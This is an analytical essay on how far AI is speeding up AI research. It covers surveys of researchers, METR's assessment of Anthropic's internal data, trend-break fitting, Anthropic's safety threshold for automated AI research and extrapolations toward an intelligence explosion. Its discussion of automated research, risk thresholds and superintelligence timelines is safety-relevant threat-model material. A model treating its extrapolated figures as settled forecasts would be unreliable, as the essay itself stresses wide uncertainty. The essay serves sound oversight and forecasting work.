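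How much a harness adds depends on the task. On the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final AIDE² harness, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original harness. Both had a budget of $20 per run, so Gemini 3 Flash may have done better partly because it is cheaper and could make more attempts. On the machine learning contests, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness. These results fit Ord's expectation that gains from better software run out while the underlying model stays the same.

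In experiments that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents have also sped up the training of small models and found better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. But the models they trained did not do the next round of research, so these experiments don't show whether one improvement speeds up the next. To test that, someone would have to train a frontier model with the agents' methods, have it do the next round of research, and compare the improvement it finds with what the old model would have found. Each round would take months and a large share of a leading company's chips.

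## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial, and participants don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, defining value as whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median answers to three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

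Respondents also answered one of the value questions for a year earlier and a year later. Their median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The gain rose by 0.7 in the first year and they expected it to rise by 0.5 in the second, so they weren't predicting that it would accelerate.

The 1.3 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, though AI had slowed them down. People can therefore accurately remember impressions that were wrong.

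### Why one person can give several numbers

METR attributes the gap between speed and value to AI changing which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends four hours, a tenth of her working week, using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Repeating the whole week's work without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so she can truthfully say she worked 3.9 times as fast.

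But without AI she would never have spent three weeks on a website. If AI made her week's work worth 20 percent more, its value rose by a factor of only 1.2. Under Cotra's square-root formula, her labour uplift is then 1.2 squared, or 1.44.

Respondents to METR's survey don't seem to have calculated their answers carefully. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work, and another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced in the same month without AI. Someone who would need two months should produce about half the value in one, but the two sets of answers didn't match. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. It expected larger numbers for this question because people lose time when they divide up work, but the answers weren't clearly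 larger.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses transcripts of coding sessions rather than people's impressions of their speed. A language model read 5,305 sessions from seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Compared with the time the staff spent, the savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, partly for the reason the website example shows.

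METR's own employees reported less value from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff know about its earlier findings and correct for them. They may also overcorrect, or do work that AI helps with less.

The sample is also a problem, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who use AI most reported the largest gains. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

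The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. That is roughly what one would expect from people who think AI has made their work much more valuable, but METR considers it weak evidence. Some people offered more than their entire estimated wage, and employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

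Anthropic has published staff estimates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Todd cites the results for two models in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The median gain for Claude Opus 4.6 was twofold and the mean was 2.5-fold, and answers ranged from 1.3-fold to eightfold. The geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. In November 2026, Cotra cited informal self-reports of about twelvefold gains from staff using internal models.

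The table's last column shows what each figure would mean for overall progress if it were a true labour uplift. It uses a formula from Greenblatt, who raises the uplift to the power of 0.55 to get the research multiplier, then assumes that algorithms drive two-thirds of AI progress and training compute the rest.

| Models used | Who answered | Reported gain | Implied overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
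| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 staff | 2 (median) | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 people, in a Slack poll | 4 (geometric mean) | 1.8 |
| Internal models, late 2026 | Staff, informally | about 12 | 2.9 |

The rise from 2 to 12 isn't a reliable trend, because the groups differed and the questions may have too. Anthropic published almost no details of the Mythos poll and didn't say what it meant by productivity.

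Greenblatt made this complaint in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He wrote that if the fourfold figure were a true labour uplift, his median estimates of the time remaining would fall from four years to about 1.3 for an automated coder, and from five years to about 2.5 for AI that matches people at AI research. Most of that change would come from learning that existing models were much closer to automating research than he had thought, and less from expecting faster progress.

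He didn't believe the figure. His low-confidence guess was a labour uplift of about 1.55, which gives an overall speedup of about 1.2 under his formula. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic wrote that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a 5.3-fold uplift would double the pace, and a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Even with the lowest weight on labour that he finds plausible, a fortyfold uplift would more than double the pace. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of research or its poll wasn't measuring labour uplift.

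Todd was sceptical as well. Mythos had scored unusually high on the capabilities index, possibly because AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but he thought other explanations were more likely. For instance, Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model.

The sceptics look somewhat less convincing since METR found a roughly twofold overall speedup at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The 1.8 implied by the Mythos poll is closer to METR's estimate. But METR's estimate also covers months when staff had stronger models, and AI didn't cause all of the acceleration. The twelvefold figure implies a larger speedup than METR found, so it may well be too high, though Greenblatt's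 formula could also be wrong.

Staff can also report a fourfold gain while their company reports a smaller one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Both figures could be right if the company meant overall progress and the staff meant their own labour.

### A survey used to rule out automation

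Anthropic also used a staff survey to decide whether a model was dangerous. Opus 4.6 had top scores on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on 16 employees' answers. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

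METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people would have given that answer whether they each saw a 49 percent chance or no chance at all.

Five respondents had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up with the people whose answers implied low risk. It reported that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it read only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and the original risk report counted the missing answer as a no.

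The wording may also have affected the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do, the opposite of the usual worry in surveys about productivity.

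METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. But it objected that Anthropic's overall argument considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still become much faster.

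### What forecasters expect

AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers how likely the intelligence explosion argument is to be broadly correct. The question described AI systems doing nearly all research and development, with a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2022, 54 percent of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better, compared with 51 percent in 2016. These results are surprisingly favourable for an argument that many people consider fringe, but the question used a threshold of a tenfold speedup, which is much less than a hundredfold one.

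Survey answers depend heavily on wording. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. The paper takes this sensitivity as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject. An aggregate of two forecasting websites gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. People who build the technology tended to expect it sooner than the academics did, and Anthropic and OpenAI named dates like 2027 and 2028.

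Surveys are more useful for this dispute when they separate when AI will be able to do research from what would happen next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. They were asked to assume that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance of a more than threefold acceleration. Even someone who thinks 2027 is far too early can answer that question. But eighteen people are too few to represent any wider group, and even strong confidence in a threefold acceleration would be little evidence about a hundredfold one.

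Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are also relevant to the argument, although human-level AI requires a broader range of abilities than automated AI research. If AI automated its own research by 2030 and progress then became a hundred times faster, AI would probably match lawyers and accountants soon afterwards. An academic who forecasts human-level AI in 2047 must therefore expect automated research to come late, to speed up progress much less, or to improve other abilities slowly.

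Several well-known forecasters have changed their minds since METR published its findings on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel, who had doubted that AI could manage without human experts, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Greenblatt had already changed his forecast because of AI's success on very large, easily checked software tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30 percent, and warned that his guesses were "pretty reflectively unstable".

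These revisions mostly show how forecasters interpret new measurements, so treating METR's finding and the forecasts it changed as separate evidence would count much of the same information twice.

### Surveys alongside direct measurements

Surveys are still useful alongside direct measurements. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, used employee surveys and about 15 interviews, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Employees can describe which parts of their work AI has changed and what they still wait for, which a capabilities index can't measure. Surveys are also cheap to repeat, even at companies that would never give outsiders access to their training data.

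Greenblatt and METR disagree somewhat about whom to ask. Greenblatt would rather hear from a few employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they aren't typical. METR wants large enough samples, and suggests asking managers or people who study productivity inside the company, who may be less biased than employees judging themselves. It also proposes asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them.

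## Measurements inside AI laboratories

A company's internal records can show whether its models are improving faster, which staff surveys cannot. METR studied such records at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

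### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR also mentions data on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and on reinforcement learning. Anthropic shared its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

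METR had benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Even so, METR saw far more than it had for earlier models. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 mainly on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR judged it a "roughly on-trend" advance. In September, METR (2026) based its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. The June judgement is consistent with the November one, since a model can be on trend after the trend has steepened.

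Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

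Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome fast progress, but Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, so it isn't clear which result the company would have preferred. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

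### Fitting a trend with a bend in it

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. To look for an acceleration, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a break date *T*:

- before the break, score = *a* + *b* × *t*
- after the break, score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time in years, *b* is the old slope and *c* is the extra slope after the break, so the speedup is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with help from a Claude model and estimated the later slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

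The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

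So the index alone can't rule out a speedup of only 10 percent. METR's overall estimate of about a twofold speedup also relies on evidence it couldn't publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3-fold or threefold.

The choice of break date can also mislead, because random variation nearly always makes some date look like a turning point. A sound test has to allow for that. Climate scientists have the same problem with global temperatures. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, fits a bent line to temperatures since 1970 and finds that the best-fitting break is 2012, when warming goes from 0.18 to 0.35°C per decade. He thinks warming has sped up, but he criticises another paper's test because it would find an acceleration in many simulations that have none. In the AI data, a break in October 2025 also leaves only a year of data after it.

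The speedup estimate depends just as much on the years before the break, because they set the old pace used for comparison. METR warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow in those years. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent gains would be a speedup of only 1.45 times.

When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case the true speedup is probably closer to 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their earlier models look better than they were and hide part of the acceleration. Lambert's warning that laboratories treat benchmarks as targets applies here, though steady tuning would affect both slopes. Tuning would create a false acceleration at Anthropic only if it had increased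 after October 2025.

In April, Epoch AI used a different method to avoid assuming one shape of trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to public models' scores, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later scores, then added the next data point and repeated the test. On three of its four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate precisely.

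A single straight line fit the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The result fits the suspicion that progress has accelerated mainly where laboratories train hardest, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. METR also says that the link between its index and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

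### One big jump or a faster pace?

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. Opus 4.7, a smaller model that followed it, scored close to that trend. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one leap and otherwise kept its usual pace.

A short record makes these possibilities hard to tell apart. Suppose the index rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 7 points once. Six months after the break, the best score is 14.5 points higher, which looks like a pace of 29 points a year. After a year it is 22 points higher, which is about 1.5 times the old pace, whereas a true doubling would have added 30 points. The newest models are therefore the most informative, and several of them were unreleased.

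METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. With these models included, the scores kept climbing, which made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, an estimate rose from about 1.7 in a Haiku model's system card to 1.9 once METR added the most recent internal models.

The unreleased models add less information than the same number of independent models would. dprkay points out that two of them have the same dates as public models and are probably versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

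dprkay thinks there was both a jump and a faster pace. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the graph quite well. If the slope changes only ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, it is 1.69 times the old one. So most of the acceleration remains even if AI's help contributed nothing to the jump at Mythos Preview. dprkay guesses that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently.

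A larger training run is the obvious explanation for the jump. Anthropic could presumably have used the same algorithms in Opus 4.7, so better algorithms alone don't explain why that model was so much weaker. METR, which saw the training compute figures, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. A larger run could still explain the jump if compute for the largest models grew at its usual rate and Opus 4.7 was trained with much less than those models.

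The Opus models have since improved even faster than the Mythos models, at about 35 points a year by dprkay's fit. Anthropic may be training them on output from the Mythos models, a technique called distillation. If so, the Opus models should stop improving faster than the Mythos models once they catch up.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives roughly the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

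The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues now test many ideas they would have dropped when coding each one took a day or two. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's "favored interpretation", which a note identifies only as a factor other than AI.

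Reinforcement learning is the most serious rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist raised it in response to METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. On the public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not good enough at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If each company sped up once, at different times, the industry has not doubled its pace twice.

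METR accepts part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress was still fast in October 2026. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic is not good evidence that AI helped.

A better argument for METR's view is that a laboratory can't keep moving compute into reinforcement learning. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If the gains from that shift are running out and progress has not slowed, something else must be replacing them. AI assistance is the obvious candidate, though a larger research staff could also be finding better training methods. METR was in a good position to test this because it saw compute figures for each kind of training. Outsiders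 can't test it, and they have reason to treat the 80 percent as a loose estimate. If the true share were 40 percent, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4.

AI contributes to AI research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

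### What the code figures add

Anthropic's public data on merged code gives a separate check on when AI began to help. According to Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models worked on their own for longer. Anthropic calls the resulting eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

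Kwa used this record to estimate labour uplift, and his simplest formula gives the 2.8 mentioned earlier. That formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for less of a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing. He then varied how easily one can replace the other, shown as σ in the table below. This σ is different from the one for labour and experiment compute in the growth models.

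| σ between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can substitute for other work. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code then requires AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, but researchers also have far more time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold speedup is enough to produce eight times as much. These effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

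The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Programmers in METR's first trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, according to a rough central estimate. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 would reduce it to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be only about 2.

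Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025. Output per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters. He also considers code that people would not have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

A labour uplift of 2.5 is less than METR's finding seems to imply. Under the formulas that Greenblatt and Cotra use, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6. An uplift of 2.5 would make progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. But Kwa counted only AI's help with code, and his data end in June, before Anthropic's staff had the models they were using in October. These two limits could explain much of the gap.

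The timing of the code figures supports nostalgebraist's view of late 2025. With code output at 2.5 times the old level, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by less than 20 percent. AI's help with coding therefore can't explain most of a doubling that began in October 2025, though it could explain considerably more by the middle of 2026.

Anthropic has also published results from internal tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. No outside party has audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.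 They also measure ability at particular tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will be ready.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

A speedup of two matters to Anthropic for a practical reason. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy's recent changes. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July, two conditions must hold:

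1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's estimates have moved towards that threshold. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and said it was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In August it still publicly put the speedup below twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI. In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

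The private version of the August report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

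METR was right about that, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public statement could reasonably have imagined a speedup of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

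Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold by now. METR's evidence seems to meet the second condition, which requires only a plausible link to AI. Whether it meets the first is less certain, because that condition compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past. METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow one for Anthropic, so twice that pace could still be less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

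### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR studied only one company, and its estimate of 1.4 for all developers combines Anthropic's models with everyone else's, so it isn't a measurement of any other laboratory. The evidence about OpenAI mainly shows how much AI its researchers use. dprkay reads a chart that OpenAI published as showing that daily AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in the five weeks to August 15. Even if the real cost is a tenth of what customers would pay, dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings unless agents become cheaper. Rising use suggests that researchers find the agents worthwhile, but a company can double its spending on agents without doubling its rate of progress.

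OpenAI's public scores give some reason for caution about Anthropic's. According to nostalgebraist, the rate of improvement in OpenAI's models has increased only once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since. If agents had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one might expect a second acceleration at OpenAI, which also uses them heavily. But the effect could be too recent to show in released models, and much of the evidence for a lasting change at Anthropic came from unreleased ones.

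There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind. Naam's comparison includes the length of tasks that AI completes in Google's internal work, but this doesn't show how fast Google's models are improving or how much AI contributes. METR's tests of public models partly substitute for inside access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast but becoming harder to measure.

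An assessment of OpenAI with the same access would help settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. OpenAI got its large gains from that method in 2024, so a second acceleration among its unreleased models would be hard to explain as a late start with it. Without one, Anthropic's doubling would look more like catching up with OpenAI.

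## Extending a twofold speedup to a hundredfold

The day after METR published its twofold figure for Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

### From twofold progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra starts from the pace of progress and works back to how much help researchers must be getting:

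1. Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. Algorithms must therefore be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra calculates 2.5 to 3 times, then uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Under the square-root formula, the labour uplift is the square of that gain, or 4 to 9.
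3. Easy ideas run out sooner at the new pace, while Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the uplift must be about 10.

Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR's range for the overall speedup is 1.3 to 3. If AI caused all of that speedup, and compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, the labour uplift could be from 2.6 to 25 before the third step.

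Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is consistent with the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR has found that people who report very large gains tend to overstate them.

The third step depends on the returns to research, *r*. Suppose an ordinary year makes algorithms three times as efficient, and they have now improved at 2.5 times that pace for six months. They are then about 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If doubling research effort doubles the pace, the uplift needed to keep going is

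2.5² × 2.3^(2/*r*).

With an *r* of 3.5, this comes to about 10, which is Cotra's figure. With an *r* of 1, close to what Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI, it comes to more than 30, well above even what the staff reported. If METR's twofold figure is right and has held for about six months, returns are probably better than the OpenAI data suggest. That conclusion is much weaker if Anthropic reached that pace only recently, as dprkay suspects.

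### What a hundredfold would take

Under the same square-root formula, a research multiplier of 100 requires a labour uplift of 10,000. Researchers would in effect do 27 years of work each day.

Going from 10 to 10,000 takes about ten more doublings. If the rise in staff estimates from 4 in April to 12 in November were a real trend, the uplift would be doubling every four or five months, and ten more doublings would take until about the middle of 2030.

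A ten-thousandfold increase in research labour is conceivable, since Chan and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's chips imply about that much. But adding workers helps less than speeding them up by the same factor. If doubling the workforce makes it only about 1.5 times as productive, 10,000 times as many workers give an uplift of 250 and a research multiplier of 16. Chips also can't run AI researchers and experiments at the same time.

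The formula leaves out several things that could greatly change the answer. If a laboratory also had ten times the experiment compute, an uplift of 1,000 would be enough. Better research judgement would have a similar effect. But if labour can't easily replace experiments, no uplift is large enough. So 10,000 is neither a forecast nor a proof that a hundredfold speedup is impossible. It does show how far the claim goes beyond the evidence, since an uplift of 10 is only a quarter of the way to 10,000, measured in doublings.

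Reaching a hundredfold pace is also easier than staying there, because ideas keep getting harder to find. One month at a hundred times the old pace would make algorithms roughly 9,000 times as efficient, so the same chips could supply about 9,000 times the labour. Holding the pace would take only about 190 times the labour if *r* is 3.5, so progress would accelerate further, but about 90 million times if *r* is 1, so progress would slow sharply. Under this formula, progress accelerates when *r* is above 2 and slows when it is below 2.

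### What "compounding" means

Cotra's one-year date does not follow from the tenfold uplift alone, because a large uplift could happen once and not compound. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, contrasts a one-time doubling with a speedup that compounds from twofold to fourfold to eightfold.

The time until the next doubling depends on how much better AI has to get first. Suppose, for simplicity, that the overall pace of progress took a year to double. If the next doubling requires the same amount of progress, it takes six months, because AI is now improving twice as fast. The one after that takes three months, and all later doublings happen within a year of the first. This is the same halving series as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, and one simple way to reach a date like Cotra's.

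The table shows the results under other assumptions. The last column gives the time to reach an overall speedup of about 50, which is roughly what a research multiplier of 100 would bring.

| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace, compared with the last | Overall speedup after one more year | Time to an overall speedup of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | no limit | just under 1 year |
| 1.5 times as much | 5.3 | 2.2 years |
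| Twice as much | 4 | 4.7 years |
| 3 times as much | 3.3 | 17 years |
| No further doubling | 2 | never |

All five rows start from the same twofold speedup. Choosing between them requires comparing one doubling with the next, and Anthropic has been through only one. The first row is also physically doubtful, because its third further doubling would take six weeks, half as long as a typical training run for a leading model. Training runs are the kind of delay that Ord warned about.

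Linch argues that further speedups are likely because AI already helps this much without being generally intelligent. That is a good reason to expect a better AI to help more, but not to expect the gains to arrive faster each time, which the first two rows require. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the shift to self-amplifying progress need not happen at any particular level of capability, so we can't infer from a twofold speedup that the shift is near.

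Superintelligence could still come soon without compounding. Linch writes that reasonable extrapolations from a one-time doubling lead to superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. Accepting those dates therefore doesn't require accepting a hundredfold speedup.

### Davidson's two updates

Tom Davidson, whose simulations of a software intelligence explosion appeared a year before METR's report, draws the same distinction between early automation and an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moves strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, because AI is already better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He moves only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate once that happens.

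To explain the second judgement, he divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. He then asks how much METR's finding should change one's view of each stage.

He changed his mind most about how much labour better AI supplies. A moderate rise on the capabilities index seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to think.

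Davidson is more cautious about whether labour keeps raising research effort while experiment compute lags behind. He thinks METR's finding rules out the strong view, suggested by some economists, that extra labour would hardly matter because compute would limit progress. His reason is that progress has sped up as labour growth accelerated, even though compute growth did not. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the argument.

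The production function from the growth models shows why today's speedup can't settle this. The table weights labour and experiment compute equally, and σ again measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute.

| σ | Research multiplier at a labour uplift of 10 | Overall speedup | Research multiplier at a labour uplift of 10,000 | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
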